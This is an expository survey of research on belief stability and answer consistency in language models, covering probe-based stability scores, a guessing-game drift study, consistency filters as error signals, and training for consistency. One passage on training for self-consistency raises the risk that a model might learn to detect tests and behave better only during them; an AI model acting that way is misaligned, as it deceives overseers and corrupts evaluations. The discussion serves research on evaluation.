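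On Leitgeb's theory, the agent must withhold belief from a claim with a probability of 99.9%. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life. In *Pluralism about Belief States*, Pettigrew objects that Leitgeb assumes a single kind of state plays all the roles of belief, when there may be several kinds that each play some of them. If that is true of language models, a test of what a model asserts and a test of how it plans could detect different states, both of them real.

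We also can't use the account to determine whether a system has degrees of belief. A tester who treated answer frequencies as probabilities would conclude that the program that always picks option A gives Sydney a probability of 100%, whatever else the prompt contained, and would count the program as perfectly stable.

### Graded belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn Leitgeb's requirement into a score. A belief that fails for one claim x is different from a belief that fails for nearly all of them, so they count the share that it survives:

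stability of P = (number of claims x with Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of claims x)

Here x covers every claim that the model doesn't disbelieve, except P itself. Suppose the imaginary model has only five such claims. They are that Sydney is the capital and the four below:

| Claim x | Pr(Sydney is the capital given x) | Above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament meets in Canberra | 0.40 | No |
| Sydney is Australia's largest city | 0.72 | Yes |
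| Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.70 | Yes |

The stability of the belief about the capital is 3/4, or 0.75. If the claim about the bridge also has a probability of 0.70, and none of the other claims affects it, its stability is 1. The model gives both claims the same probability, but one is more fragile. (Norminsk and Jamoates are invented names from the study. A model should neither believe nor disbelieve claims about them.)

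Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All came out between February 2024 and March 2025, so they are well behind today's best. The statements covered three domains: which country a city is in, which conditions a drug treats, and what a word means. Each domain had true statements, false ones and ones with invented names. The procedure for each model and domain was:

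1. Train a probe on the model's internal activations to classify statements as true, false or neither.
2. Apply the probe to new statements. If it returns "true", count the statement as a belief, and if it returns "false", count it as a disbelief. "Neither" means that the model suspends judgement.
3. Set the threshold to the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs.
4. Train another probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P", and use it to estimate Pr(P given x) for every pair of a belief and another claim that the model doesn't disbelieve. There were roughly 700,000 to a million pairs each time.

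The thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. With three classes, "true" can be the most probable class with a probability well under 50%, so some of what the study calls beliefs are weaker than what people usually mean by the word. A single weak belief can also lower the threshold, which makes all the others look more stable.

| | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability of a model's beliefs (median model) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
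| Share of variation in stability explained by belief probability (median R²) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Median difference in movement | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

Belief probability typically explained less than half of the variation in stability, whereas R² would be close to 1 if stability were just another way of expressing probability. Some of the remaining variation could be measurement noise, so the researchers checked whether the same claims were unusually stable or fragile for their probability in different models. This was true in 99.0% of comparisons between two models, although the median correlations were modest, from 0.23 to 0.31. Noise specific to one model wouldn't produce this pattern, but a feature of the sentences, such as a rare name, might, because every model was given the same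 sentences.

Larger models didn't have consistently more stable beliefs.

### Do stable beliefs survive objections?

The researchers next tested whether the score says anything about behavior. They paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. The model judged each statement true or false, and then the user objected three times without giving any evidence, for example by asking "Are you sure about that?" If u₀ is the probability that the model gave to its first answer, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the probabilities of that same answer after each objection, then:

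movement = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3

The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The differences were small, typically one to three percentage points per objection. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one, and it included zero in the other 24. The overall direction is more convincing than any single result, although the 36 combinations aren't independent, because each model appears three times and several models are related.

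The formula also ignores the direction of movement, so a model that becomes surer of its answer after each objection counts as moving, even though it hasn't given in.

The result also depends partly on how the researchers estimate Pr(P given x). When they applied a probe to sentences of the form "x and P" and calculated the conditional probability from its output, less stable beliefs moved more in 26 of the 36 combinations. The two methods ranked beliefs similarly, but the alternative put most scores close to 1. A stability score of 0.88 therefore means little on its own. The scores are more useful for ranking beliefs measured in the same way.

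### How much does the score depend on related beliefs?

Dies and colleagues introduce the idea with a model that believes Oslo is in Norway but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. This conflict would barely change their score. In the city domain, a model had about 1,200 claims that it didn't disbelieve, and the score weights them equally, so failing on the claim about Sweden would lower the stability of the claim about Norway by less than 0.001.

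The city data contain about four statements for each real city, so nearly all the other claims x are about different cities and are irrelevant to the claim being scored. Learning that Surat is in India shouldn't change the probability that Oslo is in Norway. If a claim's score is well below 1, the main reason must be that unrelated sentences changed the probe's reading.

The training labels for "Given x, P" also don't depend on whether x supports P. If x is true or contains an invented name, the sentence gets the same label as P alone. If x is false, the label is "neither". So "Given that Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway" is labelled true. The probe therefore learns to classify P with another sentence in front of it, but the labels don't train it to recognise evidence.

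The score may therefore measure how well a belief survives irrelevant context more than how well it fits with the model's other beliefs. Surviving irrelevant context is part of stability and takes more than repetition. But a memorised sentence might also score well, because the wording of P never changes and the score doesn't test the consequences of P.

### Does it escape the answer key?

The formula for stability doesn't include whether a statement is true. If the probe classifies a false statement as true, the measure counts it as a belief and scores it like any other, which all-correct consistency can't do.

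The researchers used right answers at an earlier stage, when they trained both probes with truth labels. Suppose a model firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that detects what the model treats as true will classify that statement as believed, but a probe that detects signs of actual truth may not, if the activations also contain information that points to Canberra. If the model is right about almost all the training statements, the labels can't distinguish these two kinds of probe, but if it is wrong about many of them, training pushes the probe towards detecting the truth rather than the model's beliefs.

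The probe for "Given x, P" has a further bias. When P is false, the probe's training labels are never "true", whatever x is. If the probe learns this pattern well, it will give a false belief a low probability for every x, so the belief will look unstable however firmly the model holds it. False beliefs could therefore score lower than true ones partly because of how the probe was trained.

Comparing the probe's results with the model's own answers provides a partial check on the probe. In the challenge experiment, Dies and colleagues kept only pairs in which the probe and the model's answers classified both statements as true. Their published counts imply that at least 87% of the possible pairs remained in every combination of model and domain. So the statements that the probe classified as true were usually ones the model would also call true, although a model that answers "true" to everything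 would pass this check too.

For questions with no answer key, such as the effect of a $15 minimum wage, a tester would have to train the probe on another subject and hope that it still worked. Dies and colleagues always trained and tested their probes within one domain. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, probes failed on negated sentences, so a probe trained on one subject may not work on another. A tester could instead label the training statements with the model's own answers across many wordings. This would remove the need for an answer key, but the probe would then reflect any habit that shapes those answers.

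### A secret choice in a guessing game

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has no right answer until the model chooses one. The model sees ten numbers or ten things, secretly picks one, and answers yes-or-no questions from another model that tries to guess it. After each turn, the researchers ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, which item it picked. The main conversation continues without that exchange, so the model never sees its earlier reports.

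The drift rate is the number of times the reported target changes, divided by the number of turns. A separate language model also judged whether the yes-or-no answers in each game contradicted one another.

| Model | Drift, numbers | Drift, things | Contradictory games, numbers | Contradictory games, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
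| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 27% | 29% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 33% | 0% | 2% |

Every model changed its reported target at least once in nearly all its games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning named a different number every time, yet the judge found no contradictions in its answers. Sampling doesn't explain most of this, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. (They couldn't for some reasoning versions, including Claude's.)

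### An unstable choice, or no choice?

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models fail to maintain a goal. This assumes that a model picked a target at the start and later switched to another, but it may never have picked one. The prompt required the model to hide its choice and answer only yes or no, so nothing in the conversation recorded a target.

Suppose the list includes 12, 35 and 73, and the model names 73 in a side branch. The guesser then asks whether the number is above 50, and the model says no. If the model had really chosen 73, it should have said yes. If it was only improvising answers that fit together, 73 was one of the numbers still possible, and after the "no" it has to name another. The side question also asks for the target "you selected", so the model has to name something even if it selected nothing.

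Improvising would explain how GPT-4o could change its reported number so often without contradicting itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning seems to have failed even to improvise consistently in the number game, since 81% of its games contained a contradiction.

A model could report the same target throughout even without a record of it. The model processes the opening list again at every turn, so a fixed rule, such as always taking the first number, would give the same target each time. The drift therefore shows that the models had no such rule or didn't follow it.

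A tester could separate the two explanations by checking whether each yes-or-no answer is true of the target the model named just before. If it usually is, the named target probably guides the answers, and a later change is real drift. If the answers fit that target no better than they fit the other remaining items, the model probably hasn't chosen one. Luo and colleagues also report that targets shift unless the model's choice appears in the conversation, which suggests that models can keep to a target once it is in the text. On this evidence, I would not treat the drift rates as a measure of unstable beliefs, because most of them can be explained at least as well by the model never having chosen a target.

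Either way, we can infer little from the result about beliefs such as that Sydney is Australia's capital. Whatever a model has learned about the capital is in its weights and available at every turn, whereas a secret choice exists only if the model makes one during the game.

Luo and colleagues also tried to train the drift away in Qwen-2.5-14B, using the number game. One method trained the model on its replies to the side question. Another penalised it when its probabilities for the ten numbers moved away from those in its first report.

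| Training | Drift | Contradictory games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| On replies to the side question | 32% | 14% |
| Penalty for changing the probabilities | 14% | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% |

The penalty cut drift by more than half, but the judge still found a contradiction in every game. The model had learned to repeat a number without using it to answer questions, much like the model that insists Australia's capital is Sydney but says an ambassador would be sent to Canberra.

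### A model with stable, false beliefs

Suppose a model firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It also believes that parliament meets there and that the embassies are there, and it has no doubts about any of this. The measures would give these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All-correct consistency | 0% |
| Agreement rate | 100% |
| Probability above a threshold | A belief |
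| Leitgeb's requirement | A belief, if it survives every claim that the model hasn't rejected |
| Graded stability | High if the probes detect what the model treats as true; low or missing if they detect actual truth |
| Movement under bare objections | Little or none |
| Drift in the guessing game | No result, because the game tests a secret choice |

Dies and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong judgement would be very stable but not reliable if it resisted all counterevidence. Leitgeb's requirement can even make a false belief easier to keep when the model has related false beliefs. The imaginary model that was undecided about where parliament meets failed the requirement because it had to consider that parliament might meet in Canberra. A model that is sure parliament meets in Sydney has already rejected that possibility, so the requirement no longer tests the model's belief against it.

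## What consistency can say about correctness

Companies often use language models where checking every answer would cost too much, or where nobody knows the right answers. One common method is to ask each question several times, accept the answers that stay the same and send the rest to a person. This method uses consistency as a sign of accuracy, although the earlier sections tried to separate the two.

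It assumes that consistent answers are more likely to be right. One reason to expect this is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so wrong answers are less likely to match. By the earlier formula for expected agreement, with k options and a chance p that each answer is right, the probability that two matching answers are right is:

p² / (p² + (1−p)²/(k−1))

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that two matching answers are right (four options) |
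|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 87% |
| 90% | 99.6% |

Agreement is evidence that an answer is correct only if the model's chance of being right, p, is better than guessing among k options (p > 1/k), and it is evidence of error if p is worse than that. The threshold is higher when the model's errors concentrate on one wrong answer. If a model only ever gives Canberra or Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example, p has to be above 50% before agreement helps. Without an answer key, a tester can't easily tell which questions have one dominant wrong answer.

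### Evidence that the signal is real

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the assumption in three forms, each about several answers to one question:

- A right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
- Right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
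- A right answer is more similar to all the other answers than a wrong answer is.

A tester can apply only the third statement without knowing which answers are right. The researchers collected 30 answers to each question from eight datasets, which covered question answering, summarisation and writing database queries. On average, all three statements held on all eight datasets.

They then scored each answer by its average similarity to the other 29. The usual measure of such a score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The best version of the score reached 0.85 on questions about a passage, 0.80 on trivia and 0.76 on database queries. Scores based on the model's token probabilities reached 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62.

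Two features of the experiment probably make these results look better than they would in practice. First, for questions and summaries, the researchers counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and they also measured similarity between answers by shared words. Two answers that share words with the same reference will tend to share words with each other. The AUROC was lowest for database queries, where the researchers avoided this problem by running each query and checking the result. Second, they mixed answers sampled at six temperatures, up to 1.5. An answer sampled at 1.5 is more likely to be both unusual and wrong, so the score may partly reflect the temperature. Xiao and colleagues did find that mixing temperatures strengthened the effect.

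A newer test adds irrelevant context instead of only repeating the question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, they mentioned tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They took 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and defined cross-contextual consistency as 1 minus the distance between the two distributions of answers. The table gives average AUROC for 16 of the study's 26 models, because the other ten answered only the statistics questions.

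| Benchmark | Cross-contextual consistency | Repeating the question | Paraphrasing it | Asking for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Writing code | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Short factual questions | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| High-school statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

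All three kinds of consistency predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence, which barely predicted it. The added sentences improved prediction on every benchmark, but by less than 0.08 over simple repetition. On high-school statistics, even the best measure was only slightly better than chance. The 16 models tended to answer a cluster of questions in that benchmark consistently but wrongly, which the researchers attribute to shared misconceptions.

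The definition can also count an inconsistent model as consistent. A model that guesses at random produces similar distributions of answers with and without the extra sentence, so it can score close to 1 even though its individual answers keep changing.

### How many errors pass a consistency filter?

A company can't work out from AUROC how many wrong answers it would end up accepting. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, the financial study mentioned earlier, gives the counts needed to do so. The study took 200 questions from each of four sources: two levels of an exam for investment analysts, an exam for market technicians, and a set of calculations from financial tables. It altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each kind of change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered them.

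Each of the 23,170 observations combines the answer to an original question with the answers to three changed versions of it. The researchers scored consistency from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.80, which they describe as standard for this kind of filter.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.80 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.80 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
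| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The rows show that an inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one, so consistency is related to correctness. But the "wrong" column shows that 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60%, were in the consistent group, because about 90% of all answers were consistent. If consistency had nothing to do with correctness, that group would have contained about 90% of the errors.

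Suppose a company accepts the consistent answers and has a person check the other 2,378. The checker will find 801 errors, compared with about 207 in a random sample of the same size. But 5.8% of the accepted answers will still be wrong, compared with 8.7% of all answers. Consistency is therefore much more useful for deciding what to check first than for certifying that the remaining answers are right.

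The researchers take the 77.7% of consistent errors that were identical in every version as evidence of a stable wrong preference. The figure seems to reflect the question format instead. For multiple-choice questions, the consistency score is:

consistency = 1 − H / ln n, where H = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ

Here n is the number of answers, and qᵢ is the share of them that choose option i. With four answers, the score is 1 if all match and 0.59 if three match, with no possible value in between, so every multiple-choice observation above the cut-off must consist of four identical answers. The three multiple-choice exams account for 942 consistent errors and the calculations for 271. The number of consistent errors with identical answers is also 942, so apparently all the multiple-choice errors counted as identical and none of the calculation errors did, perhaps because the model wrote the same number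 in different ways.

The scoring also largely explains why raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 1.00 reduced consistent errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of observations. For multiple-choice questions, every cut-off from 0.60 to 1.00 selects the same answers. The researchers concluded that the problem doesn't depend on the threshold, but with more versions of each question, a stricter filter might catch some of these errors.

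The share of errors that passed the filter varied from 48% on the easier investment exam to 83% on the calculations, so a company can't assume that a filter tested on one task will work equally well on another. The researchers recommend first checking a small labelled sample, which requires right answers for only those questions. If the true error rate among accepted answers were about 6%, a sample of 200 would contain about 12 errors, giving an estimated range of roughly 3% to 10%.

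### Can a second model catch consistent errors?

A second model could expose one model's stable errors if it didn't share them, but the evidence on whether models share such errors conflicts. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as self-consistent if a model's default answer and 15 further samples were all the same wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

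In the financial study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong in 159 of 4,264 shared cases, compared with about 45 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If each model was consistently wrong in about 5% of these cases, as in the whole study, it shared roughly 70% of its consistent errors with the other.

The tasks may explain much of the difference. Tan and colleagues used open questions on trivia and science, which allow many wrong answers, while most of the financial questions offered only a few options. Hard questions and faulty answer keys also make errors coincide. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are also much newer models, and errors seem to become more alike as models improve. A second model will probably catch some stable errors, but the 9.6% figure does not reliably predict how many it will miss on an exam.

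Tan and colleagues also tested existing error detectors on self-consistent errors. A detector based on the variety of a model's answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on those that didn't. This was almost inevitable, because the second group was selected for having no variety. Probes that read the model's internal activations did better, at 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Adding a probe of a second model's activations as it read the answer raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93, but training either probe requires right answers.

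### Are more consistent models more accurate?

A customer might also want to use consistency to choose between models. The paraphrase study described earlier, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, compared accuracy with the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer to every wording. The correlation was −0.51 for models with up to 15 billion parameters, meaning that the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, but 0.79 for larger models.

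A graph of consistency against accuracy forms a U. The models on the right are accurate and consistent, partly because right answers necessarily match. The models on the left did about as well as guessing, and several of them probably always chose the same option number. These all belong to the smaller group, so they may account for much of its negative correlation. A model with near-perfect consistency could therefore be either the best or the worst, and a customer needs some other evidence of competence to know which. Asking the models to reason step by step usually raised accuracy by less than three percentage points while lowering consistency by about 7%, so accuracy can also rise when consistency falls.

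Even among competent models, the more consistent one isn't always more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. Across models and tasks, the rank correlation between agreement and having a right majority answer was always positive, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. The table covers GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. It counts the most common of the 50 samples as the model's answer, and the set of questions varied somewhat between models.

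| Model | Wrong overall | Share of questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but accepting only its high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by just four percentage points. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the same filter would have lowered it by 12. Ding suggests that training on human preferences may have concentrated GPT-4.1's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but didn't test this explanation. Shuffling the answer options showed that some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions. These models date from April 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

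A higher proportion of larger models' errors may also be stable. Tan and colleagues tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models and found that errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this continues, a consistency filter will catch fewer errors in better models and miss a larger share of the errors they make.

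### Should wrong answers be inconsistent?

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) say in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* that a reliable model should be consistent in its right answers and inconsistent in its wrong ones. Such a model would best serve users who treat consistency as a sign of truth.

To measure this, they first asked a question and recorded the model's answer. They then asked it again as 20 multiple-choice questions, each offering the model's own answer, three alternatives and "unsure", and counted how often the model chose its original answer. One of their scores is:

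(share right × consistency when right) − (share wrong × consistency when wrong)

This formula gives different scores to the three imaginary models from the section on all-correct scoring. When consistency is measured by agreement rate, Model A, which is always right, scores 1. Model C, which gives random wrong answers, scores about −0.33. Model B, which repeats its wrong answers, scores lower, at −1, because it is more consistent.

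Zheng and colleagues tested 26 models, and none came close to the ideal. Each tended to be more consistent when right than when wrong, but the more consistent a model was when right, the more consistent it usually was when wrong, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.81 depending on the prompt. Larger models were more consistent in both cases. The researchers call this a notable flaw in current models.

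Their argument is strongest for questions about things a model could not have learned. They wrote 3,000 of these, about invented people or future events, such as who will lead a country in 2040. A model has no information that favors one answer over another, so its probabilities should be spread across the possible answers and its guesses should vary. If it names the same leader every time, its consistency wrongly suggests that it has such information.

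The argument is weaker for errors that a model has learned. If its training text often gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model may assign most of its probability to Sydney for the same reason that it assigns most of it to Paris when asked about France. The model can't follow a rule to vary its wrong answers unless it can identify which ones are wrong, and then it should correct them.

Such a rule doesn't help someone who wants to measure a model's beliefs. A stable wrong answer is valuable evidence of a belief, because separate pieces of knowledge are less likely to explain two matching mistakes than two matching right answers. Training a model to vary its false answers would hide the beliefs the tester is looking for.

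These purposes need different scores. Zheng and colleagues report consistency on right and wrong answers separately, and a tester interested in belief can use both figures without treating consistency on right answers as good and consistency on wrong answers as bad. A model could also give the same answer every time with a stated confidence, such as "Sydney, but I'm only 60% sure", which would be consistent and still warn the user. The poor results for stated confidence above suggest that many models can't yet do this reliably.

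### Training a model to be consistent

*Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes making consistency a goal of training as well as something to measure. Developers usually train a model on one answer at a time, which can miss problems that appear only when answers are compared. For example, a model might agree with one user that the flavor enhancer MSG is harmful and with another that it is safe, and each reply may look acceptable by itself.

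Their rules have the same form as the logical checks on forecasts. A set of answers scores 0 if it follows the rule and −1 if it breaks it, and training maximises:

ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency score

The weight λ sets how much consistency matters. Some rules require the same answer, for example when only the user's stated opinion changes. Others require different answers, for example to two claims that contradict each other.

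Pres and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that writing good rules may be as hard as fixing the original problems. They reply that language models can do much of the judging, because it is easier to judge whether two answers conflict than to write answers that don't. Another is that strict rules may make a model worse at tasks where context should change the answer, and they accept that nobody yet knows how much worse. A third is that pressure to be consistent everywhere could give a model a stable picture of itself, which might help it detect tests and behave better only during them. They don't think this is decisive, because a model that describes its own behavior accurately should be easier to oversee, but they want developers to keep testing for deception.

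The main objection here is that a model can satisfy the rules with useless answers. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They suggest training for consistency together with helpfulness, or training for consistency last while keeping the model close to its earlier behavior. Both should discourage empty answers, but keeping the model close to its earlier behavior also preserves its stable false beliefs.

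### What happens when agreement is the reward

Results from a simpler method, test-time reinforcement learning, show that these risks are real. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes how a program samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that match the majority, without needing an answer key.

The imaginary model from the first section says Sydney 60% of the time, Melbourne 30% and Canberra 10%. Suppose each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(2q), where q is the chance that another sample would agree with it, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After three rounds, the model says Sydney 98% of the time. Its expected agreement rate has risen from 46% to 96%, while its accuracy, the chance that it says Canberra, has fallen from 10% to 0.2%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most likely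 answer drives its probability towards 1, whether or not the answer is right.

The same process can raise average accuracy at first. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 30% of the time on each of 30 others, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model no longer gives the right answers it sometimes gave to the other 30. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong more often on harder problems. Training can therefore remove right answers on more of those problems.

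Training can also go wrong through effects shared across questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes cases in which the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, and in the extreme the model collapses to giving the same answer to every problem. The paper's explanation is that every problem reinforces any influence that pushes all answers in one direction, such as a preferred number, while only the problem itself reinforces what the model has learned about it. Larger training sets therefore made collapse worse. In the experiments, removing the shared influence prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back.

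This may also help explain why majority rewards sometimes work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that whether they can replace checked answers depends on whether the errors in the reward share a component across a batch of problems. If the wrong majorities have little in common, their effects on the model may largely cancel out.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, a training bonus for exploring other answers kept more right answers among the samples and raised the chance that at least one of 32 was right. But it lowered the chance that a single answer was right, compared with training without the bonus.

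A developer can catch uniform answers by including questions whose answers must differ. A model that gives "Sydney" for every country's capital would pass every paraphrase test, but it would break a rule that France and Australia have different capitals. Uninformative answers are harder to catch this way, because "I'm not sure" doesn't contradict anything. On Zheng and colleagues' questions about invented people, "I'm not sure" is also the best possible answer. On ordinary questions, a model that always declines to answer scores 0 by their formula, which is higher than the score of any model whose consistent errors outweigh its consistent right answers.
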